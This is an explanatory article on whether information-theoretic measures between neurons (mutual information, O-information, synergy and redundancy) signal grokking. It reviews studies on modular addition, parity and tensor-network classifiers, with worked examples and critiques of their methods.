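# Mutual information, synergy and redundancy between neurons as signs of grokking

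## Grokking, and what it means for neurons to share information

In grokking, a neural network begins to generalize, often suddenly, long after it has fitted its training data. Generalizing means giving right answers on examples outside the training data. In most training runs, this ability grows roughly in step with accuracy on the training examples. A network that groks instead gets every training example right early on but fails on most others for thousands of further training steps. It then begins to get those right as well, with no change to the data or the training procedure.

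Several researchers have proposed predicting grokking by measuring how a network's neurons or layers share information, but their findings disagree. Some link grokking to synergy (information available only from several neurons taken together), some to redundancy (information that several neurons each carry), and some to the information that one layer holds about another.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small networks to fill in the missing entries in tables of arithmetic operations. Each number was a separate abstract symbol, so nothing in the data indicated that 5 lies between 4 and 6. In their most striking run, on division modulo 97 with half the table as training data, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps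 to come close to perfect.

### Addition modulo a prime

Much of the later work uses addition modulo a prime number p. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 97, for example, the correct output for 60 and 50 is 13, because 60 + 50 = 110 and 110 − 97 = 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs and 97 possible answers. Researchers train the network on a random fraction of the pairs and test it on the rest.

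In a typical run from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a two-layer network on 1,882 pairs, a fifth of the table. Training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000. Test accuracy then stayed at about 20% for thousands of steps before rising sharply, and it passed 99% at step 33,000. The grokking step is the step at which test accuracy first passes a stated threshold (99% here, often 95% elsewhere), and the plateau is the flat stretch before it.

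Manir and Rupa describe 20% test accuracy as near chance, but a random guess would be right only about 1% of the time. The accuracy is probably higher because their network adds its internal codes for a and b, so it cannot distinguish (a, b) from (b, a). About a fifth of the test pairs are training pairs with a and b swapped, so a network that has only memorized the training pairs also gets these right.

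The length of the plateau is hard to predict from accuracy. Manir and Rupa repeated the two-layer experiment with five random seeds, which set the starting weights. Four networks grokked, generalizing 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps after they fit the training data. The fifth had not grokked when training ended at step 400,000. During the plateau, there is almost no way to tell from the two accuracy curves whether a network is about to generalize or never will.

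This is the main reason for wanting a progress measure, a quantity computed during training that is meant to show movement towards generalization before test accuracy does. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed that such movement occurs. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It fitted the training data quickly but generalized only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They then analyzed the trained network to work out how it adds.

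It works much like a set of dials. The network turns each number into an angle, represented by a sine and a cosine, and combines the angles of a and b with the trigonometric identities for sums. A full turn brings a dial back to its start, just as counting modulo 113 does. The network used five dials turning at different speeds, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies. Once they knew the five frequencies, they could go back to earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and check how much of the mechanism was already in place. Two of their measures do this:

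- Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the dials start to work.
- Excluded loss is the error on the training data when those frequencies, and only those, are gone. It rises as the network comes to depend on the dials for answers it had previously memorized.

The network memorized the training data until about epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose because the general mechanism was forming. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorized solution, and test loss suddenly dropped only then. The jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual change.

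These measures are limited as warning signs because one needs the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as the usual pattern, in which researchers derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then evaluate it on earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues note that their measures apply to one task and do not predict when the jump will come. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, where the trigonometry of modular addition does not help.

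Information theory looks attractive for studying grokking because its quantities can be computed from activations alone, without knowing what algorithm the network is learning. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) make this case in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* and apply one such quantity, the O-information, to a grokking network. They add that taking a network apart piece by piece depends on human effort and judgment, and can miss what the pieces do only in combination.

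### A neuron as a random variable

A trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations (the numbers its neurons output). Information theory deals with random variables, and here the randomness comes from the choice of input. If we fix the weights at one checkpoint and draw a pair (a, b) at random, each neuron's activation is a random variable. All the activations depend on the same pair, so they have a joint distribution, and we can measure how much knowing one neuron's activation narrows down another's.

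In practice, researchers run a set of inputs through the network and record the neurons' activations. Clauw and colleagues, for instance, treat each of the 250 neurons in their network's hidden layer as a list of activations, one for each input. Repeating the measurement at each checkpoint produces a curve that can be compared with the accuracy curves.

Two neurons in the same layer can share a lot of information without exchanging signals, because both respond to the same features of the input. The amount they share also depends on which inputs are used, so the training pairs alone may give a different value from the full table. Activations are real numbers, and it is difficult to estimate their entropies reliably from a finite number of them. The definitions are easier to follow with variables that take only a few values.

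### Entropy, mutual information and two ways to go beyond pairs

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the outcome. A number drawn evenly from 0 to 96 has log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits. A neuron that gives the same output for every input has none.

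The joint entropy H(X, Y) applies the same formula to pairs of values. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, and unlike a correlation coefficient, it detects any kind of dependence. Two variables can each share no information with a third and still determine it together, as in modular addition. Let c be a + b modulo 97, with a and b drawn uniformly and independently. Knowing a alone leaves every value of c equally likely, so I(a; c) = 6.6 + 6.6 − 13.2 = 0 bits, and the same holds for b. Knowing both determines c exactly, a gain of 6.6 bits. Measuring a, b and c only in pairs would therefore not reveal that they are related.

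Mutual information can be extended to a larger set of variables X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) in more than one way. Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

C(X) = Σⱼ H(Xⱼ) − H(X)

It is zero when the variables are independent and grows as they constrain one another. Dual total correlation starts from the joint entropy instead, and takes away the part of each variable's entropy that the others do not explain:

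B(X) = H(X) − Σⱼ H(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ)

X₋ⱼ stands for all the variables except Xⱼ, and H(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ) is the uncertainty about Xⱼ that remains once the others are known. B includes only randomness that at least two variables share. *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2019) describes C as the strength of the collective constraints on a system and B as its shared randomness.

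### The O-information

Rosas and colleagues define the O-information, short for information about organizational structure, as the difference between the two:

Ω(X) = C(X) − B(X)

A little algebra gives the form that researchers usually compute. The leftover uncertainty H(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ) equals H(X) − H(X₋ⱼ). Substituting this into B contributes n copies of H(X), and the definitions of C and B each take one away, which leaves

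Ω(X) = (n − 2)H(X) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)]

A positive value means that redundancy dominates, a negative value that synergy does. Two small systems show why the sign works this way.

Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are copies of one fair bit. Each has an entropy of 1 bit. Any pair, and all three together, also have an entropy of 1 bit, because the extra copies add nothing. The total correlation is therefore 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Any two copies determine the third, so the dual total correlation is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The O-information is 2 − 1 = +1 bit. The longer formula gives the same result, (3 − 2) × 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1.

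Now let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits and let X₃ be their XOR, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The four possible combinations, 000, 011, 101 and 110, each have probability one quarter, so the joint entropy is 2 bits. Each variable alone has 1 bit of entropy. Every pair, including those with X₃, takes its four possible values equally often and so has 2 bits of entropy. The mutual information of each pair is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The variables are pairwise independent, but any two of them determine the third. The total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit and the dual total correlation is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, so the O-information is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. The longer formula also gives (3 − 2) × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

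The copies are heavily constrained and have little randomness to share. In the XOR system, a single rule links a larger amount of randomness, and the rule can be detected only by considering all the variables together.

With two variables, the O-information is always zero. The factor n − 2 vanishes, and leaving out one variable leaves the other, so the sum becomes H(X₁) − H(X₂) + H(X₂) − H(X₁) = 0. Total correlation (C) and dual total correlation (B) both reduce to mutual information in this case. Even two neurons that are exact copies of each other have zero O-information. Adding a third neuron independent of both doesn't change this. If the copied neurons are fair bits, C and B are each 1 bit and cancel. The O-information reflects only dependence that involves three or more variables, so a study that also covers pairs has to measure mutual information separately.

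Rosas and colleagues proved that the two worked examples are the extremes. For n binary variables, the O-information is at most n − 2 bits, which is reached only by n copies of a fair bit. The minimum is 2 − n bits, reached only when n − 1 of the variables are independent fair bits and the other is their sum modulo 2. The same holds for variables with m equally likely values, with the limits multiplied by log₂ m and the sum taken modulo m. Addition modulo 97 is therefore an extreme case of synergy, because the O-information of a, b and c is −log₂ 97, or about −6.6 bits, the lowest value three such variables can have.

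The hidden neurons of a network that has learned the task need not be synergistic, even though the task is. The −6.6 bits describe the inputs and the answer, and a network can compute a synergistic function with neurons that largely duplicate one another. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, 433 of the 512 neurons mainly followed one of the five key frequencies, and 44 of those followed the same one, so considerable overlap between neurons would not be surprising. Whether synergy or redundancy dominates after grokking has to be measured.

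An O-information near zero does not show that redundancy and synergy are both absent. Suppose each of three variables consists of two independent parts. The first parts are three copies of a fair bit, and the second parts form an XOR system. Because the entropies add, the O-information is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for three independent coins, although this system contains one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy.

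### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition, an older framework from Williams and Beer's *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), tries to measure redundancy and synergy separately. It splits up the information that a set of sources carries about a chosen target. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain the idea with two letters. If one contains an encrypted message and the other contains the key, they convey the message only when combined, which is synergy. If both contain the same plain text, they convey it redundantly.

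For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y there are four parts, or atoms: the redundancy R, the unique information U₁ and U₂ that only one source carries, and the synergy S. Ordinary mutual information ties them together:

- I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂
- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The left-hand sides follow from the data. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so infinitely many solutions fit. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third shows what can be known without further assumptions:

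R − S = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y)

For three variables X₁, X₂ and Y, redundancy minus synergy equals the O-information. Shannon's quantities determine this difference, but calculating redundancy and synergy separately requires a definition of redundancy that Shannon's theory doesn't provide.

Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any source provides about each possible outcome of the target, averaged over outcomes. Critics soon pointed out that if the sources are two independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them, this definition gives 1 bit of redundancy, and hence 1 bit of synergy, although the sources have nothing in common. A definition under which independent sources cannot be redundant about a copy of themselves gives zero for both. Redundancy minus synergy (R − S) is zero under either definition, so we cannot choose between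 them by measurement.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that no decomposition can have all three of these properties of ordinary information: its parts are never negative, information about a two-part target adds up part by part, and relabeling the values changes nothing. A synergy value in bits therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used to calculate it.

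The amounts of redundancy and synergy also depend on which variable is the target. In an example from Williams and Beer, the target has three equally likely outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. One source reveals only whether the outcome is 2, and the other only whether it is 1. By their definition, the sources have 0.58 bits of redundancy about the target and 0.33 bits of synergy. If the first source and the target swap roles, the synergy is 0 because the old target completely determines the new one, and the redundancy is 0.25 bits. The difference R − S is 0.25 bits in both cases because it equals the O-information, which treats all variables alike.

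For work on grokking, the main difference between the two tools is that partial information decomposition can address whether neurons jointly carry information about the right answer, while O-information makes no reference to the answer. A strongly negative O-information could therefore reflect a joint pattern unrelated to the task. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy, and they argue that claims of emergence should rest on synergy about task-relevant outcomes. The evidence they cite in partial support of the conjecture comes from Clauw and colleagues, who measured the O-information between neurons, with no target.

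The O-information is attractive because it remains usable in large systems. With three sources, new kinds of atom appear, such as the information available either from source 1 alone or from sources 2 and 3 together. In general, there is one atom for every collection of groups of sources in which no group contains another. For n sources, the number of atoms is a Dedekind number minus two, but there are only 2ⁿ − 1 equations.

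| Sources | Equations | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit just below six sources. Nine sources give about 3 × 10⁴¹ atoms, and nobody knows the exact number for more than nine. Researchers who want to keep the decomposition therefore compute a few chosen atoms, or decompose many small subsets and combine the results. Computing the O-information of n variables takes 2n + 1 entropies, or 501 for a hidden layer of 250 neurons: one for the whole set, one for each variable, and one for each set with a variable left out.

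## The claim that synergy between neurons brings about grokking

The idea that synergy drives generalization came from a study of networks that learned at an ordinary pace. In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) argued that a network generalizes because its decisions emerge from several neurons acting together. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds to recognize handwritten digits in MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and reached at least 96% accuracy on both sets.

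In each layer they computed the O-information of many multiplets, which are subsets of the available variables. Every multiplet contained the correct digit and some neurons, which ties the measurement to the task. With two neurons and the digit, the O-information equals redundancy minus synergy about the digit, but in larger multiplets it also includes dependence among neurons that is irrelevant to the digit.

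For each size of multiplet, or group of neurons, the researchers used the lowest O-information they could find as the layer's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. A layer of 20 neurons has 38,760 groups of six, few enough to check them all. For larger groups, they started with the best group found so far and added one neuron at a time, which is fast but can miss the true optimum.

Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy dominated in the last. Clauw and colleagues suggest that early neurons detect general features that many digits share, such as edges, while late neurons specialize in particular classes. This is a guess based on the measurements, since they did not examine what any neuron detects.

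They also tested whether the synergistic neurons mattered by resetting the most synergistic group in each layer to its initial weights and retraining it with the other neurons frozen. Accuracy dropped less than when they did the same with randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons by their individual mutual information with the digit worked about as well as choosing at random. So the search found useful groups that ranking neurons one by one missed, at least in these small networks. But the experiment covers only trained networks, so it can't show whether synergy appears before, with or after generalization.

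### Following synergy through training

In 2024, Clauw and colleagues measured synergy and redundancy during the training of a network that groks. They concluded that grokking is a phase transition caused by synergistic interactions between neurons. This is a much stronger claim than saying that synergy and accuracy change at around the same time.

Their network adds modulo 97. It has one hidden layer of 250 neurons with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, and an output layer. They trained it on 40% of the table, about 3,760 pairs, with AdamW, a common optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the error gradient. Each step used the whole training set, so the order of the examples added no randomness. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

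They obtained the curves for synergy and redundancy as follows:

1. Group the 250 hidden neurons into 10 clusters.
2. Estimate entropies with a Gaussian copula, which replaces each variable's values by their ranks, maps the ranks onto a normal distribution and then applies the formula for normal variables.
3. Compute the O-information of every multiplet. The lowest value represents synergy and the highest represents redundancy.
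4. Rescale the curves to run between 0 and 1.

For k variables with a joint normal distribution, the entropy in nats is

H = ½ ln[(2πe)ᵏ |Σ|]

where |Σ| is the determinant of their covariance matrix. The determinant shrinks towards zero as the variables become closer to being linear combinations of one another. This formula uses only correlations between pairs, but it can still give a negative O-information. Suppose two variables each have a correlation of 0.6 with a third. If they are uncorrelated with each other, the O-information of the three is −0.27 bits. If they also have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, it is +0.21 bits. In the first case the two contribute different things to the third, and in the second they largely repeat each other.

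Clustering makes the exhaustive search possible. Ten clusters have only 968 subsets of three or more members, whereas 250 neurons have more than 2.5 million subsets of exactly three.

Searching for both extremes can reveal redundancy and synergy that would cancel in a single value for the whole layer. If a layer contained three copies of a fair bit and a separate XOR system, the search would find the copies at +1 bit and the XOR system at −1 bit. Synergy and redundancy can also rise together, because the two curves come from different groups of neurons. The group at either extreme can change between checkpoints, so a smooth curve may not track the same neurons throughout.

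Rescaling loses further information, including whether the O-information is negative. Suppose the lowest O-information in one run is −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3 bits at three checkpoints, and in another run it is +0.9, +0.5 and +0.7 bits. Plotted as synergy and rescaled, both become 0, 1 and 0.5, although synergy dominates the chosen group throughout the first run and never dominates any group in the second. The rescaled curves still show when a quantity rises and falls, but we cannot compare their heights. A synergy curve at 0.8 and a redundancy curve at 0.3 do not mean that synergy is larger.

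### Five phases, and an awkward last one

With low weight decay, Clauw and colleagues divide training into five phases: feature learning, emergence, divergence, delayed emergence and decoupling. The names reflect their theory that emergence is synergy, which they see occurring twice, once early and once after a delay. They argue that the distinct phases before grokking make it possible to anticipate when it will occur. They also tried using an early peak as a warning sign and ran experiments on sub-networks of neurons.

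The decoupling phase complicates the claim because synergy falls while test accuracy rises. If the generalizing network relied on synergy between its neurons, we would expect synergy to stay high as accuracy improved. Perhaps the network needs synergy to form the general solution but not to use it. That would fit the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied, where the general mechanism formed during the plateau. But it would also mean that high synergy is not a sign that a network has generalized, and that the order in which synergy and accuracy change matters more than how high synergy is.

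The 2024 paper gives the low weight decay as 0.01 in its text and 0.1 in its figure captions. The difference would matter to anyone repeating the experiment, because weight decay strongly affects how long the plateau lasts.

Clauw and colleagues then changed two settings that influence grokking. In one experiment they raised weight decay to 2.0, which is 20 or 200 times the low setting, depending on which figure for the low setting is right. In another they removed weight decay and started from large weights, with a scale factor of 8. Liu and colleagues had already used large initial weights to induce grokking on images. Clauw and colleagues conclude that weight decay and weight initialization can both enhance the emergent phase.

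This makes the link with synergy more credible than a single setting would, but it does not show that synergy causes grokking. Stronger weight decay shrinks every weight and can make whole neurons inactive, which changes the correlations throughout the layer, and it also speeds up generalization. Weight decay could therefore change both synergy and accuracy without either affecting the other.

Physicists usually establish a phase transition by checking that a change becomes sharper as the system grows. This experiment used only one network width and one modulus, so it could not check this. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists the 2024 study among several that describe grokking as a transition, and notes a rival account that likens it to the slow relaxation of glass.

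Some later evidence for the emergence view comes from a very different kind of network. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the next step of systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. It had 500 recurrent neurons with fixed random weights, feeding a small trainable layer called the bottleneck. They summarized the bottleneck's activity in three dimensions, V, and measured how much better V predicts its own future than the individual neurons Yⁱ do:

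Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Yⁱₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

A flock of birds illustrates the idea: the position of its center is a better guide to where the flock will go than the position of any one bird. Ψ fell early in training, reached a minimum and then rose to its maximum. Rajpal and Goodman associate the rise with grokking. Networks with more predictable summaries also had lower prediction error, including on systems they had not been trained on.

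However, prediction error fell steadily throughout training, without the long plateau and late jump that define grokking. Ψ also subtracts shared information once for each neuron that carries it, so Ψ can rise because redundancy falls, even if synergy does not increase. Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary for generalization.

### Why synergy might come late

Riedl and Rosas give a reason to expect synergy at the jump. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. If a single feature of the input helps predict the answer, the weights attached to it have a clear gradient from the start. If only a combination of features is informative, changing one weight at a time barely affects the error, so the gradients are close to zero.

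They infer that training first favors redundant representations. Synergistic ones appear only when the optimizer finds a coordinated set of weights, at which point the gradient becomes useful. This would make their conjectured shift to synergy sudden.

They cite as part of their support *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), in which Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks to report the parity of k particular bits hidden in a random string of n bits. With bits written as +1 and −1, the parity is the product of the relevant bits. Parity extends XOR to k bits. Knowing even k − 1 of them gives no information about the result, so a learner that has found only some of the relevant bits still predicts no better than chance. The networks did learn parities of two to four bits in strings of up to 30, usually after a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error.

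The gradients in this task are small but not zero. Barak and colleagues show why with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. If the input has five bits, the first two of which determine the label, and the neuron is trained to correlate with the label, the gradient is −3/16 for each relevant weight and +1/16 for each irrelevant one. The first update therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three.

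With 51 bits, four of them relevant, the same formula gives gradients of about 0.0011 for relevant weights and 0.00007 for irrelevant ones. This difference is present from the first step, though it is small enough that the noise in a small batch of examples would hide it.

Barak and colleagues conclude that training gradually amplifies this signal and does not "stumble in the dark" until it finds the answer. In a random search, some networks would learn almost at once by luck, but none did in a million random trials. The time to learn depended mainly on the initial weights, and much less on which examples the network saw. This supports Riedl and Rosas in expecting a late jump in accuracy, and it counts against the idea that nothing useful happens until the optimizer finds the right combination.

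Synergy alone does not make a function slow to learn, either. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four bits hidden among d inputs:

- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both functions depend on the same four bits and contain the four-way product. In the first function, the staircase, z₁ is informative by itself. Once the network has learned z₁, z₂ becomes easier to find, then z₃ and then z₄. The second function has no such steps, so the network must find all four bits at once. The leap of a function is the largest number of new variables that a network has to learn together, which is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the product. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with leap k takes roughly d^(k−1) training steps, or d steps if k is 1. They prove a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks.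 In a simulation with 100 inputs and a function that required several leaps, the error fell in stages with long plateaus between them.

The plateaus in that work are not grokking, because the network receives new examples at every step and has no fixed training set to memorize. Barak and colleagues also used new examples at every step in most of their experiments. They did see grokking when they reused a small training set with weight decay, so parity can produce both plateaus and grokking. But the theory of flat gradients mainly explains why learning a joint function is slow, and does not by itself explain why a network fits the training data so much sooner than it generalizes.

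In modular addition, a network must also combine inputs to memorize the training set. Suppose the training set contains 40% of the table for addition modulo 97. Each value of a then appears with about 39 values of b, each giving a different answer. Knowing a therefore cuts the possible answers from 97 to about 39, which provides 1.3 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the answer. The other 5.3 bits require knowing b as well. If gradients were too flat for a network to learn from combinations of inputs, memorization should also be slow, but networks fit such training sets quickly.

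An explanation therefore has to distinguish between two ways of combining the inputs, one that works only for the training pairs and one that works for the whole table. Riedl and Rosas cite *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) for the coordinated set of weights. Cullen and colleagues compare two such solutions in a small network trained on modular addition. They treat each solution as a basin in the landscape of possible weights and measure how quickly the region of nearly minimal error shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. By this measure the general solution is simpler than the memorized one, so statistical theory ranks it higher. However, the theory does not predict when training will move from one solution to the other, and it does not involve synergy between neurons.

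Flat gradients also follow from synergy in the task, but the conjecture is about synergy between hidden neurons, and the two kinds of synergy need not match. The gradient argument therefore makes a late change plausible but does not determine its direction.

### A sign flip as the test

Riedl and Rosas propose a test of their conjecture but do not run it. The test is to track the O-information of the hidden layer during training. The results would support the conjecture if the O-information flipped from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and if penalizing the O-information delayed the jump. They would count against it if the O-information drifted smoothly along with training accuracy.

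The 2024 curves, which Riedl and Rosas count as partial support, cannot settle whether synergy brings about grokking, because rescaling removes the sign and each curve follows an extreme group of neurons instead of the whole layer. Synergy also falls during decoupling, which fits poorly with the idea that a network becomes synergistic as it generalizes. The expected direction is also in dispute, since *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) treats learning as a change from synergy to redundancy.

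The proposed outcomes also leave out the case where the O-information declines steadily throughout the plateau. It then might not flip within the jump, and it would not follow training accuracy either. This is a serious possibility because Barak and colleagues found gradual progress on parity, and Nanda and colleagues found it on modular addition. The test would be more useful if researchers decided in advance how to count this outcome.

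The O-information can change from positive to negative without any increase in synergy. Suppose a layer contains four copies of one fair bit and a separate XOR system of three neurons. The copies contribute +2 bits and the XOR system −1, so the O-information is +1 bit. If weight decay then silences two of the copies, the remaining pair contributes nothing and the total becomes −1 bit. The sign has flipped as the conjecture predicts, but the synergy has not changed. To distinguish a gain in synergy from a loss of redundancy, Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting the total amount of dependence, such as the total correlation, alongside the O-information.

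A negative value is also less remarkable than it looks. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, calculated the O-information of systems drawn at random from broad families of probability distributions, and found that synergy increasingly dominates as the number of variables grows. For ten variables with a joint normal distribution, their formula gives an average of about −7 nats. Among systems of eight such variables, it took more than a thousand random draws to find one with a positive value.

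Liardi and colleagues stress that real systems may differ from random ones, so we cannot infer from this what a hidden layer should look like before training. But it means an experimenter cannot take zero as the natural dividing line. A layer's O-information might start negative and stay negative, or turn negative only because the layer's correlations have come to resemble random ones. Riedl and Rosas themselves advise comparing the O-information with a random baseline of the same size. The choice of estimator can also change when the O-information crosses zero. Liardi and colleagues found that fitting a normal distribution to data with more complex dependence made the O-information too high, which could make a synergistic layer look redundant.

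The penalty is the more informative half of the test because it intervenes on the quantity that supposedly matters. It is feasible because information computed with the Gaussian formula is differentiable and can be part of the training objective. The penalty would have to discourage negative O-information specifically. Riedl and Rosas predict that suppressing higher-order dependence will delay or prevent generalization but leave memorization intact. The prediction about memorization provides a control, since almost any strong penalty could slow training in general. If the network fitted the training pairs as quickly as it does without the penalty but generalized much later, that would be evidence that synergy plays a specific role, provided that an equally strong penalty on something else did not have the same effect.

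## The claim that redundancy marks generalization, and why the findings conflict

The case for redundancy rests mainly on a very different kind of model. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Domenico Pomarico, Roberto Cilli and colleagues trained two three-class classifiers and tracked the O-information between each one's three outputs. It jumped from negative to positive in the classifier that learned to recognize new images, but stayed negative in the one that overfitted, doing well on its training data and badly on new data. The researchers call positive O-information between outputs "a signature of successful learning". Riedl and Rosas expect roughly the opposite inside a network.

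The first classifier sorted pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of clothing. The researchers used dresses, sneakers and bags, shrank each image to 6 × 6 pixels, and used about 900 images each for training and testing. The second classifier sorted satellite measurements of farmland in southern Italy into cropland, olive trees and grapevines, using 43 features selected from the recorded wavelengths.

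### A classifier without neurons

Both classifiers are matrix product states, a type of tensor network. Physicists developed these to describe chains of quantum particles, but they run on ordinary computers. For the clothing images, the calculation works like this:

1. Turn each pixel value x into two numbers, cos x and sin x.
2. Pick either the cosine or the sine for each of the 36 pixels and multiply the 36 numbers together. There are 2³⁶ ways to pick, so this gives about 69 billion products.
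3. Compute a score for each class as a weighted sum of all the products, with separate weights for each class.

Nobody could store 69 billion weights per class and learn them from 900 images. A matrix product state replaces these weights with a chain of small matrices, two for each pixel. Multiplying along the chain recovers any weight. The size of the matrices, called the bond dimension, limits how strongly one part of the image can depend on another. With a bond dimension of 100, the chain needs fewer than a million numbers.

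Training adjusts neighboring matrices along the chain and back again to push the score of the correct class towards 1 and the other two towards 0. One round trip is called a sweep and is comparable to an epoch. The classifier predicts the class whose score has the largest absolute value.

The three scores are the variables in the O-information. For three variables it can be written as

Ω = I(F₀; F₁) − I(F₀; F₁ | F₂)

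where F₀, F₁ and F₂ are the scores and the last term is the information that the first two share once the third is known. Because the scores are real numbers, the researchers estimated both terms from the distances between data points. For two scores, their formula is

I(X; Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(T) − ⟨ψ(Nₓ + 1) + ψ(N_y + 1)⟩

Here T is the number of points and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm except for small numbers. For each point, the method finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor (they used k = 4). It then counts the points within that distance on each score separately to get Nₓ and N_y, and averages over all points.

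Suppose the two scores are independent and 900 points are spread evenly over a square. A small square holding four of them covers 1/225 of the area, so each side spans 1/15 of a score's range, and 60 points fall within that span. With logarithms in place of ψ, the estimate is ln 4 + ln 900 − 2 ln 60 = 0. If the two scores are identical, the same four neighbors are closest on both, and the estimate is ln 4 + ln 900 − 2 ln 4, or about 5.4 nats.

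### The jump to positive O-information

For both classifiers, the O-information was strongly negative at the start, when the weights were still random. On the clothing images it jumped to a positive peak around sweep 8 or 9 and then settled. On the satellite data it rose more gradually around sweep 46 and never became positive.

In this comparison the O-information separated the two classifiers better than the more familiar entanglement entropy, which measures how strongly the two sides of the chain depend on each other and fell sharply in both. Pomarico, Monaco and colleagues (2025) had already shown in a two-class study, *Grokking as an entanglement transition in tensor network machine learning*, that such a fall does not guarantee generalization. They trained classifiers to detect liver cancer from 20 different groups of genes. The entanglement transition occurred with every group, but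 the classifier did sufficiently better than chance on independent patients in only about 60% of cases.

Two datasets are too few to establish that the sign of the O-information does better, though. The clothing images and the satellite data differ in features, noise and label reliability, and any of these could affect how the scores depend on one another.

The shaded bands around the O-information curves show the standard deviation over the six possible orders of the three scores in the formula. The true O-information is the same in any order, so the bands reflect only inconsistency in the estimator. They do not show whether a second classifier would jump at the same sweep, or at all, and the researchers do not report repeated runs with different random seeds.

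### Whether the clothing classifier grokked

Unlike a network that groks, the clothing classifier never fitted its training data. Training accuracy rose steadily and leveled off near 70%. The jump came within the first ten sweeps, with no long plateau before it.

Test accuracy reached about 90% for sneakers and slightly less for dresses, but stayed below 10% for bags. If the classes are equally common, overall test accuracy was at most about 63%, compared with 67% for a classifier that recognized every sneaker and dress but no bags. The researchers treat bags as a deliberately confusing class, but the result looks more like quick learning of two classes out of three than delayed generalization.

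Pomarico and colleagues came closer to grokking in the two-class study. They trained a classifier to tell dresses from sneakers with only about 60 images of each, and held out half of them for testing. The classifier was already overfitting when test performance jumped after about 60 sweeps, and accuracy reached 88% by sweep 100. This run can't be used to test the redundancy claim, because the O-information of two outputs is always zero.

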